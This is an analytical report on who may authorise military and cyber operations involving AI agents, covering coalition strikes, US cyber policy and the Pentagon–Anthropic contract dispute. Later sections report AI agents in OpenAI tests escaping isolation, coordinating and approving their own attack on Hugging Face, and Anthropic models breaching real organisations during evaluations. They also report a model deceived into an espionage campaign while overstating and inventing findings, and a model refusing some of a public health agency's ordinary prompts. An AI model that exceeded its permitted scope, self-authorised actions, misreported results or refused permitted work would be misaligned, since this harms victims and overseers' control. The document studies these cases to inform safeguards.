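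British ministers used this power during the war with Iran, confining their consent to Fairford and the joint British-American base on Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, according to The Business Times' *Starmer grants US limited use of UK bases in shift of stance* (2026). Westminster Brief's *Middle East* reports that the government told the Commons American bombers were not using Britain's bases in Cyprus. In July, after the United States resumed operations against Iran, a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, renewed the consent within days of taking office. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Approves US Use of UK Bases for Iran Strikes* reports that it now covered only operations to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and that Britain had earlier refused to let B-2 stealth bombers fly offensive missions from Diego Garcia.

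Refusing access to a base makes a campaign harder but seldom impossible. Six B-2s went to Diego Garcia in 2025 in a show of force aimed mainly at Iran. The War Zone's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers' Role* says a similar deployment would have been expected in the 2026 crisis, but none took place. B-2s can reach Iran from Missouri, as they did in June 2025, but the flight takes far longer than from Diego Garcia, so each aircraft can attack less often.

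Limits on purpose are weaker than limits on place, because anyone can see which runway a bomber uses. Chatham House points out that Britain's limit would require an American pilot flying from Fairford to spare a launcher that threatened only American troops, which pilots may find hard to accept. Britain relies largely on the Americans to apply the limit. In May a member of parliament asked whether the defence secretary reviews target-level information before approving such missions. In another answer headed *USA*, Carns (2026) repeated the terms of the March agreement and said that Britain considers the legal basis and policy rationale for all its support.

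### One ally's AI, another ally's weapon

NATO accepts that its members' rules of engagement may differ and tells forces working together to understand one another's rules. In practice, pilots follow the stricter of the coalition's rules and their own country's, and planners try to assign them missions that both allow. An AI agent complicates this because whoever set it up decided what it treats as a proper target.

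Suppose an American agent proposes striking an oil depot that funds an enemy's war, and headquarters assigns a Dutch jet. American military lawyers accept attacks on industries that sustain a war effort, but many allies think the law allows much less, so the proposal may be correct by American standards and still unlawful by Dutch ones. The United States also records in *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, that it defines "target" more narrowly than NATO does and may follow its own doctrine in coalition operations.

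The Dutch officer with the red card has to judge the proposal by Dutch rules, and he can refuse it. But he can struggle to find out enough to judge it, because the Americans may not share the intelligence behind it and he may have no Dutch sensor in the area. Allies had this problem before AI. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s hit an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosives inside blew up and killed at least 70 civilians. An official Dutch inquiry reported in 2025 that the Netherlands had depended heavily on its partners' intelligence. An agent that merges dozens of feeds would make it even harder to see where a claim came from.

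The proposal should therefore include its evidence: the age of the newest image, any disagreement between sources, and the country whose rules the agent applied. The state carrying out the strike also needs enough time to question the proposal. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) recommends delegating authority so that European forces can target faster, while balancing speed against legal and ethical safeguards. Delegation helps if the officer given that authority can see the evidence, but otherwise it only speeds up approval.

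Coalition software could also store each country's caveats and assign only aircraft from countries whose rules allow the strike. This would prevent some mistakes, such as sending a jet across a border that its government has told it not to cross. But the software would also find the most permissive country for every target within seconds, which would bring the coalition closer to attacking all 90 targets in the earlier example.

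### Signatures from several organisations

Engineers could extend the gate between the patrol boat's agent and its gun to several organisations, so that it acts only if at least *k* of the *n* organisations approve. The missile depot example involves a sensor state, a host state and a striking state, so *n* is three.

1. The agent fills in a proposal with fixed fields: the depot's coordinates, the munition, the permitted hours, a ceiling on expected civilian deaths, an expiry time and a serial number.
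2. An officer in each organisation receives the same text. If she agrees, she signs it with a private digital key. The signature depends on every character, so changing one digit of the coordinates makes it invalid.
3. The gate, built into the weapon or its launcher, uses matching public keys to check the signatures. With fewer than *k* valid ones, it holds.
4. The gate compares the time, place and munition with the signed limits, and rejects a serial number that it has seen before, so that nobody can use one approval twice.
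5. Until release, any signatory can revoke its approval. An enemy could jam that message, so the gate also needs a fresh confirmation from each signatory every few minutes and treats silence as revocation.

An enemy could then stop the action by jamming, as with the patrol boat. That is tolerable for a strike on a depot but might not be for missile defence.

If an action needs *k* of *n* signatures, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block it. Under a two-of-three rule, no single state has a veto, so the host could lose control of its own runway. States are unlikely to accept that. The rule suits organisations that can stand in for one another, such as three headquarters of one alliance, any of which might lose its communications. For states with separate rights, the gate should require particular signatures, such as the host's and the striking state's, however many are needed in total.

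Another method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, shares out a secret code. To hide the code 7 so that any two of three organisations can recover it, draw the line

*y* = 7 + 3*x*

and give the organisations the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points fix the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. A single point could lie on a line that crosses anywhere, so it reveals nothing. Real systems use the remainders left after division by a large prime number, which hides the code completely from anyone with too few shares. The weakness is that two organisations that have recovered the code could use it again, for a different target. A signed proposal covers one action.

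A striking state that owns and maintains the weapon could bypass these safeguards, because its engineers could replace the gate's public keys or remove the check. British crews might similarly have found a way round the American key on a Thor missile. The host would want to inspect the gate, but should probably rely more on its ability to close the runway or withhold fuel.

### What a signature proves

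If nobody has stolen an organisation's key, a valid signature proves that someone with access to the key consented to one exact text. Such a signature would have shown what London had approved on the day of a given flight from Fairford, and an officer could not later claim to have agreed to a different building.

A valid signature is no evidence that the officer who gave it understood the text or that the text was true. Three allies could all have validly signed a proposal that repeated the database error about the school in Minab. An organisation might also let software sign routine proposals, and the gate that counts approvals would then include one that no person gave. Each signatory could be required to state what it checked and which source it used, so that "confirmed from our own image taken yesterday" looks different from a bare signature. A careless officer could still make a false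 statement, but investigators could check it against her organisation's records.

### Who answers for a shared strike

International law does not precisely apportion responsibility for a wrongful act among the states involved. The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of them as binding custom. Under Article 16, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible for its help if it knew the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful had the helping state committed it. In its commentary, the commission adds that the helping state must have intended to assist the act, but lawyers disagree about how much this changes the test. If two states commit the act together, Article 47 lets an injured state hold each of them responsible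 for it.

In the depot case, the state whose aircraft drops the bomb is responsible for the strike, whichever state's AI proposed the target. The sensor state and the host are more likely to count as helpers. The host could also fall under the UN's definition of aggression, which covers a state that lets another use its territory to commit aggression against a third. Chatham House thinks that merely allowing the use of a base would not necessarily qualify and that deeper involvement may be needed. It also thinks it is unclear whether the American missions from British bases exercised Britain's own right to defend its allies or were purely American acts.

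Article 16 handles honest mistakes poorly because it covers only knowing help. An ally that supplies a seven-year-old image of a school, believing it shows a barracks, has not knowingly helped anyone attack a school. The rule may also encourage states to stay ignorant, since a host that never asks for the target list can more easily say that it did not know. Human Rights Watch relies instead on the duty in the Geneva Conventions to ensure that others respect the laws of war, and argues that this duty becomes stronger with the practical help a state gives. On that view, Britain's leverage over missions from its runways was a reason to ask more questions. Digital signatures would make ignorance harder to claim, so a cautious government may prefer to approve a vague description.

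States sometimes argue that the international body in charge was responsible for what their soldiers did. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected that defence in the Nuhanović case in 2013. In July 1995, after Bosnian Serb forces captured the enclave of Srebrenica, Dutch troops serving as UN peacekeepers made Muhamed Nuhanović leave their compound, although they knew that the men outside were in grave danger. His father went with him, and Bosnian Serb forces killed both. Muhamed's brother Hasan, an interpreter for the UN, sued the Netherlands.

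The Dutch government argued that only the UN could be responsible, because the troops were under UN command. The court held that the same conduct can be attributed to both a state and the UN if each has effective control over it. The government had taken part in decisions about the evacuation and could have prevented the expulsion, so the court found the Netherlands responsible. It did not need to decide whether the UN was responsible too, which helped the family because the UN has immunity in national courts.

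Other courts have been less willing to hold states responsible. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights attributed the acts of NATO-led troops in Kosovo to the UN, because the Security Council kept ultimate authority over them. The Dutch ruling concerned an expulsion, and no court has to extend it to air strikes. But its reasoning fits a red card well, because a state whose officer can stop its own jet has effective control over whether that jet attacks. A host state that can only close a runway has less control over where the bombs fall, and lawyers would more naturally judge it by the rules on assistance.

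## Who can authorise an AI agent to act inside another organisation's network?

A network operation can pass through a dozen countries without any of their governments noticing. Militants, criminals and foreign armies rent servers from ordinary hosting companies, often in countries uninvolved in the dispute. An American agency that wants to delete a militant group's videos may therefore have to enter a German company's server in Germany.

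Three parties have separate claims over an operation inside another organisation's network. The operator's government decides whether its own staff, or an AI agent working for them, may act. The host state has authority over machines in its territory. The owner of the machine decides who may use it, and in many countries it is a crime to enter a computer without the owner's permission. A host state can often order an owner to cooperate, so getting the state's consent may also secure the owner's, but the operator's government cannot give consent for either. When a hosting company owns the machine, its customers still control their own files, and an agent that shuts the machine down to act against one customer harms all the others.

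### American rules on who approves

Directive 3000.09 exempts cyberspace capabilities, so other orders govern American network operations. From 2012 to 2018 the main one was Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), which Barack Obama signed. Its text, the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, was top secret but is now public.

Under PPD-20, the president had to approve any operation that the agency running it thought reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These included deaths, retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, and serious harm to foreign policy or the economy. In an emergency, the secretary of defense or another agency head could act to stop an attack without first getting the president's approval, but only with non-lethal measures that were unlikely to have such consequences.

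The United States also had to get the consent of any country where it expected to manipulate, disrupt or destroy something, and of any country hosting the American computers it used. It did not need consent for military actions that the president had approved, for self-defence with notification afterwards, or when the president decided that the need was great enough. Merely sending data through a country's networks also required no consent. Agencies normally needed an owner's consent to defend that owner's network, but the directive did not require them to get consent from the owner of a machine they attacked.

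PPD-20 left spying under older procedures and defined it broadly, so steps to avoid detection counted as part of collecting intelligence even if they disrupted something. In the earlier example, an agent copies files from an air-defence network and switches off a server to stay hidden. The agency could have treated the shutdown as part of the spying. It would have needed the president's approval only if the agency's head had thought serious consequences were likely, and nobody at the agency knew that the server fed the radar screens.

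According to CyberScoop, critics said PPD-20 delayed operations unnecessarily, while its defenders valued it as a way to consider all possible repercussions. President Trump rescinded it in August 2018. Its successor, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), is classified. In a 2020 speech quoted by CyberScoop, the Pentagon's general counsel said NSPM-13 allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive military operations. WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says* quotes a White House official who called the new process much quicker. That is plausible, since fewer people have to agree. The claim of operational success came from the administration that wrote the policy, and outsiders cannot check it.

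At about the same time, Congress gave the Pentagon more freedom to act in cyberspace. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 gave the department authority to act there and classed clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity.

The State Department wanted more say over whether to tell other countries about operations on their territory. A later agreement under President Biden gave it more input, according to PubKGroup's *Defense Would Keep State in the Loop Under New “Notifications” Agreement*.

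Some of this may no longer apply. PYMNTS's *White House Prepares Overhaul of U.S. Cyber Rules* (December 2025) reported that the Trump administration was preparing to rewrite the rules. A Nextgov/FCW report, quoted in Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, named NSPM-13 among the policies the administration would re-examine. No replacement is public, so NSPM-13 probably still governs military operations.

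On 12 August 2026, Trump added a separate procedure for private companies through the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It allows vetted American firms, under government control, to spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. Two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, run the programme and must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing.

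| | PPD-20 (2012–2018) | NSPM-13 (from 2018) | Programme for companies (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Agencies, after consulting one another, or the president | The secretary of defense, within delegated limits | Two directors from different departments |
| What those officials cannot approve | Anything likely to have "significant consequences" | Classified | Anything likely to kill or seriously injure, or to amount to a use of force |
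| Host state's consent | Required, with three exceptions | Classified | No explicit requirement, though operations must respect international obligations |

An operation must now carry more serious risks before it needs higher approval. Under PPD-20, an operation likely to cause a serious quarrel with an ally needed the president's approval. Under the new memorandum, the two directors can approve such an operation as long as it is unlikely to physically injure anyone or to count as force under international law. A classified annex may add restrictions.

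None of these public texts has a special rule for AI agents. Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, told a House committee in April that AI would automate work "in lower risk areas" so that people could concentrate on specialised tasks. Somebody must decide which areas those are, which is hard to do in advance because switching off a server can be a nuisance on one network but leave an air force unable to detect threats on another.

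### Operation Glowing Symphony

In November 2016, while PPD-20 was in force, US Cyber Command attacked Islamic State's online propaganda. According to The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies*, Cyber Command obtained login details for administrator accounts at hosting sites, deleted files such as battlefield videos, and changed the passwords to lock the propagandists out. The sites were in 35 countries, many of them American allies.

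The first consent had to come from the American government itself, and it came slowly. According to The Defense Post, the National Security Council delayed the operation because the FBI and CIA objected to attacking networks in those countries without first telling their governments. Martin reports that the FBI, CIA and State Department feared losing the countries' cooperation on intelligence, law enforcement and counterterrorism. Former officials said that cabinet members argued over whether to notify Germany in particular, according to a news report in the National Security Archive's collection.

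The case for saying nothing was also reasonable. Warning dozens of governments would have taken time and made a leak more likely, and the militants could have moved their files within hours.

PPD-20 did not settle the dispute, because its consent rule exempted military actions that the president had approved. Officials therefore argued about notification, which lets a government complain but not refuse. Nakashima (2017), in *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate*, reported that the question was still unresolved when Trump took office. Cyber Command had the passwords, so it could act without asking any hosting company.

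Cyber Command judged the operation a success that "imposed time and resource costs" on the group's propaganda, according to Starks (2020), in *DNC server feud resurfaces in impeachment battle*. The command was assessing its own operation, and the effects on the enemy are weak evidence of whether relations with allies suffered. Its internal documents, which the National Security Archive obtained, also contain a complaint that vetting the targets was too "lengthy and difficult". Much of that difficulty came from people reasonably asking whose territory the servers were on.

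Cyber Command proposed passing some targets to coalition partners to get round part of the problem, according to HSToday. If a partner acts against servers on its own territory, the host's consent is no longer in doubt. Police forces already work like this. CSIS's *How a Cyber Alliance Took Down Russian Cybercrime* describes Operation Eastwood, in which the European police agency Europol and 19 countries disrupted more than 100 servers belonging to a pro-Russian hacking group. The disruption may have been temporary, and few governments would want to share a secret military operation so widely. But where an operation is not urgent and the hosts are friendly, having the hosts act is the better method.

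An AI agent would have made the argument over notification more urgent. If the militants had moved their videos overnight to a server in a 36th country, an agent could have followed them in seconds into a state that nobody in Washington had discussed. An agent's permission should therefore list the countries and owners it covers, and the agent should stop and ask when the target moves outside the list. This limit is harder to enforce than the patrol boat's boundary line, because an internet address does not reliably reveal where a machine is. PPD-20 required "all reasonable efforts" to identify a target's owner and location, but a safer rule for an agent is to treat an unknown location as forbidden.

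### A campaign run mostly by an AI model

The intrusion Oktenli cites as a case of persuasion was an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic detected it in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself.

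People kept four kinds of decision:

- which organisations to target
- when to move from looking at a network to breaking in
- whether to use stolen credentials to go further
- what data to take

In one typical sequence, the model worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, the model spent two to six hours in a database before a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what to steal.

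The campaign had a human in the loop at those points, which were sensible ones, but it was still entirely illegitimate from the victims' point of view. The approvals counted only within the attackers' own organisation. They may also have been poorly informed, because the model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported having credentials that did not work. An operator who has ten minutes to review a false report is in much the same position as the officer who sees only what an agent has selected.

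The percentages are Anthropic's estimates about its own product, and the company sees only what people do with Claude. It did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot easily test its account. It did give some supporting detail, such as request rates of several operations per second, which no human team could sustain. The attribution to China is harder to assess from what Anthropic published.

### The Hugging Face breach

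The Chinese campaign had human authorisation but not the victims' consent. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into another company without human authorisation or that company's consent. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It reduced their safeguards and put them in isolated virtual computers, with controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's choice of test authorised the agents to attack the software in it, but not to leave the test.

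According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped, left messages for one another and looked for solutions elsewhere. On 9 July one of them took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. Two days later agents began breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they reached dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

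| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses a message board and reaches the internet without permission | One OpenAI team |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, and later resumes testing | Security leaders, who do not realise that agents are cooperating |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, having reported it to law enforcement | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
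| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI, which notifies Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | The public |

The first warning came about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. As at Minab, somebody had noticed a problem, but the people who could have acted on it did not understand it.

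Some agents recognised that they lacked permission. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and went on to consider its goal. Another paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, and a different agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The agents had developed their own approval procedure, but it did not count as authorisation because no person had given any of them the power to approve anything.

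Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. Many already had the required answer but continued for days because of a mistaken assumption that the scoring demanded more. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His generous view of OpenAI's intentions does not amount to consent to the breach.

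Like OpenAI, Anthropic lost control of some of its tests. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At both companies, people had authorised attacks on practice targets, but the agents attacked real ones. A laboratory testing such agents should use controls outside the model to block access to external systems, and should have someone ready to warn a victim within hours.

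### Proof of whom an agent acts for

For five days the public did not know whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. Under proposals for verifiable delegation, an agent would carry a digital credential stating who sent it and what it may do. The credential could use the same kind of signature as a joint strike proposal:

1. A person or organisation signs a statement that names the agent, the permitted actions, the systems covered and an expiry time.
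2. The agent presents the statement when it asks another system for access.
3. That system checks the signature and then decides, by its own rules, whether to let the agent in.
4. If the agent passes part of its task to a second agent, it can pass on only the permissions it holds, or fewer.

The last rule would have made it clear that the "GO" message carried no authority, because no chain of signatures led from the agent that posted it back to a person. Software that checked for such a chain could have ignored the order. Credentials would also help investigators trace an agent to the officer who sent it and compare its actions with its instructions.

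A credential proves only that the sender authorised the agent. OpenAI could have signed a valid statement sending an agent into Hugging Face's network, and Hugging Face would still not have agreed. The agent also needs a signature from the target's owner, and sometimes one from the host state. Companies that hire security testers already give the owner's consent when they state in writing which systems the testers may attack.

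Requiring that second signature would have helped against the attackers who told Claude their campaign was defensive testing. A system that checked for permission signed by each target could have blocked them for lacking it, whether or not the deception worked on Claude. The attackers might have switched to a model without such a check. With a rented server, it would also be unclear whether the customer or the hosting company should sign.

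Credentials are hard to use in covert operations, because a spy agency will not show one to its target and a criminal will not carry one. An agency could still keep the credential in its own records, where auditors could use it to check whether the AI agent had exceeded its orders. That would strengthen the first consent but not the other two.

### Letting companies attack

A company that breaks into an attacker's computer on its own initiative ("hacking back") still commits a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Bills to give such companies a legal defence failed in 2017 and 2019 without a vote on the House floor, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The August 2026 programme lets companies attack only on the government's behalf and with its written approval.

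The main argument for using private companies is that they would add capacity. The White House put American consumers' losses to cyber-enabled crime at $20.8 billion in 2025, and agencies are busy with hostile states. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* points out that large technology companies run vast infrastructure and sometimes have intelligence as good as a state's. Some already disrupt criminals lawfully. Smaller firms could bring specialised skills that the government's usual suppliers lack.

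The first objection is that companies may harm the wrong people. Criminals often work through computers belonging to innocent third parties, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes, and the memorandum does not say who would be liable for damage to them. A participating company may have to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract, but the memorandum does not provide for the money to go to victims.

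A company may also attack a state by accident. The memorandum excludes only groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly" under its direction, and officials must assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This is looser than CSIS's description, which says the memorandum forbids operations against groups associated with states. A Russian gang that takes some of its orders from an intelligence service would therefore be a permitted target. Moscow might well treat an attack on the gang as an American attack, and would be partly right, since the American government would have approved it. CSIS warns that working out a group's ties to a state could take months, by which time the chance to act may have gone. The default assumption avoids that delay but risks escalation.

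Participating companies' incentives are another worry, because these companies propose the operations and can sign commercial agreements with businesses that supply them with threat information. Jason Kikta, a former Cyber Command official, told SiliconANGLE that the programme was "a perpetual motion machine for billable threats". Two directors will have to resist a steady flow of proposals from firms that profit when the directors approve them. Under the memorandum, officials are also to automate parts of the programme where appropriate, and if software screens the proposals, the directors could themselves end up approving operations in a hurry.

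Written limits have failed with contractors before. From about 2010, American contractors helped the United Arab Emirates hack its targets under secret agreements with the State Department. They were not supposed to attack American servers, but by 2012 they had targeted Google, according to the Taipei Times (2019). Under the new programme, a company that finds it has strayed into an American system must stop and report it immediately. The rule is sensible, but it relies on the company to notice and report the error, and an AI agent could do a great deal of damage before then.

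Companies have their own reasons to stay out of the programme. A credit analyst at Moody's, quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump Memo Lets Private Firms Hack Back at Cybercriminals*, said other countries could see them as "extensions of state power" and retaliate. The programme may cover drug cartels, which could threaten the companies' staff. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble of the Administration’s Cyber Operations*, Bailey (2026) expects executives at the companies able to act at scale to refuse ill-defined legal risks. If he is right, the programme will attract mainly firms with less to lose and will lack much of its promised capacity.

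CSIS suggests giving participants blanket legal protection for a year, which would bring in more companies but give them less reason to be careful with other people's servers. It would be better to follow its other suggestion and start with a narrow pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. A mistaken seizure is easier to reverse than damage to a server, and seizing wallets is less likely to damage a bystander's machine in a country that has not been asked for permission.

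## Can the company that supplies the AI model refuse a use?

A company that sells an AI model to an army can try to limit the model's use in four ways. It can prohibit certain uses in the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, switch the service off if it has the technical means, or decline to sell to that army again. Most of these measures cannot stop a strike that has already begun, though politicians tend to call any of them a veto.

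Suppose the bomber is on its way to the missile depot when the supplier's staff learn of the strike and conclude that it breaks their terms.

| Power | Effect on the strike | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | None, unless officers choose to obey it. The company can complain or sue later | Few |
| Trained refusal | The model may refuse a further request, such as ranking the targets again, but the crew already have their orders | It may also refuse harmless requests that look similar |
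| Switching off | Staff lose the software, and the bomber flies on | They also lose the model's help with everything else, including damage reports |
| No future contracts | None | The army has months to find a replacement |

Refusals and shutdowns matter much more when the model is carrying out the action itself. If the supplier shut down the model while an agent was halfway through locking a port's cranes, the agent would stop, but it might leave a container hanging over a ship.

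### What Anthropic could and could not do

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic relied mainly on contract terms. The fullest public record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed it. To change Claude Gov's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone relies on it.

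Refusals that come from a model's training are harder to rule out, because Anthropic trains its models to follow human values and intentions. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Anthropic's contract allowed more than the company's reputation for caution might suggest. By January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

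### How the dispute developed

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two.

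According to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits. If Michael's account is right, the offer was more permissive than a flat ban, but the Pentagon would still have needed Anthropic's permission for the two forbidden uses, and a commander under missile attack could hardly wait for it.

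In January 2026 American forces reportedly used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that Anthropic then asked how the Pentagon was using its model, and that officials feared the company might try to restrict them. According to the court record, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an unnamed operation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

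On 24 February Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he could use to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats conflict, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

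The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the armed forces. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. On 5 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

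Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that American forces still used Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. So Anthropic's refusal did not cut off commanders' access to the model in the war's first weeks.

### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California court temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. MeriTalk reported that, after both rulings, Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could still work for other agencies.

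| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk, under the statute | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Final ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a fair hearing before acting. She also found that openly insisting on contract terms did not make a company a saboteur.

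The Washington judges applied a broader definition. They counted training a model not to perform certain tasks as manipulating it, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On their reading, the company's motive did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

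The majority's reasoning has a gap. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges relied instead on Anthropic's training of the model, its theoretical ability to send updates and the past refusals. But undisputed evidence in California showed that each update is a whole new model, which the Pentagon tests first. The remaining risk is that testers miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances, but every supplier's models carry that risk. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

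On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and no decision has been reported. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. For now, the Pentagon can still bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

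### What the other laboratories accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that they had never raised such concerns. On 9 January he had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. New contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI should therefore contain the clause, although the order does not prove that they do.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and the two parties had allegedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, but he was criticising a competitor that had just won the business. If the layer can block requests, OpenAI could have accepted broader terms than Anthropic and still have more power to interrupt an operation, because a filter restricts an army more than a promise the company cannot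 enforce.

### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

In June 2026 the White House made its position general policy through NSPM-11. The memorandum directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. A company also may not disable, degrade or materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this as a ban on "kill switches".

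The memorandum clearly bars a supplier from having the power to switch a system off. According to the facts in the California order, Claude Gov already met that requirement. The rule may matter more for suppliers that run a model on their own servers, because they could cut off access.

How the rule applies to trained refusals is less clear. If a company says before delivery that its model will not choose human targets, the government has bought a product with a known limit, and nobody has disabled anything. But an official could argue that the company has still prevented a use. The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" would support that argument, although the court was interpreting a different text.

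Under NSPM-11, agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies. They can do so for breach of contract or for the government's convenience. The rule extends to subcontractors, which matters because Claude often reached the Pentagon inside other companies' products. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as urgent operations or testing, and must report each exception within 30 days to two of the president's senior advisers.

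The memorandum does not force companies to sell, so suppliers can still refuse future contracts, though that is the power least useful for stopping a particular strike.

### Who should decide

The state's case begins with democratic control of force. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither chose Anthropic's executives. If a supplier could decide which lawful operations went ahead, it would hold part of the state's power to use force. It might also use that power to stop a government from defending people. Amodei accepted the principle, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

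Reliability is a separate argument that would apply even if every supplier had excellent judgement. Staff who depend on a model to sort reports during an attack need to know that it will keep working throughout. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that a government lawyer said at a court hearing that Anthropic might express disagreement by changing the software instead of "merely raising concerns". There is no public evidence that Anthropic has ever done this, but armies routinely prepare for failures that have not happened yet.

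Michael's more recent complaint, made in November, is broader. He said Anthropic's terms prevented the Pentagon from using the company's software for battlefield management and weapons development, Freedom Bunker reported. But according to the court record, only two restrictions were still in dispute when talks broke down.

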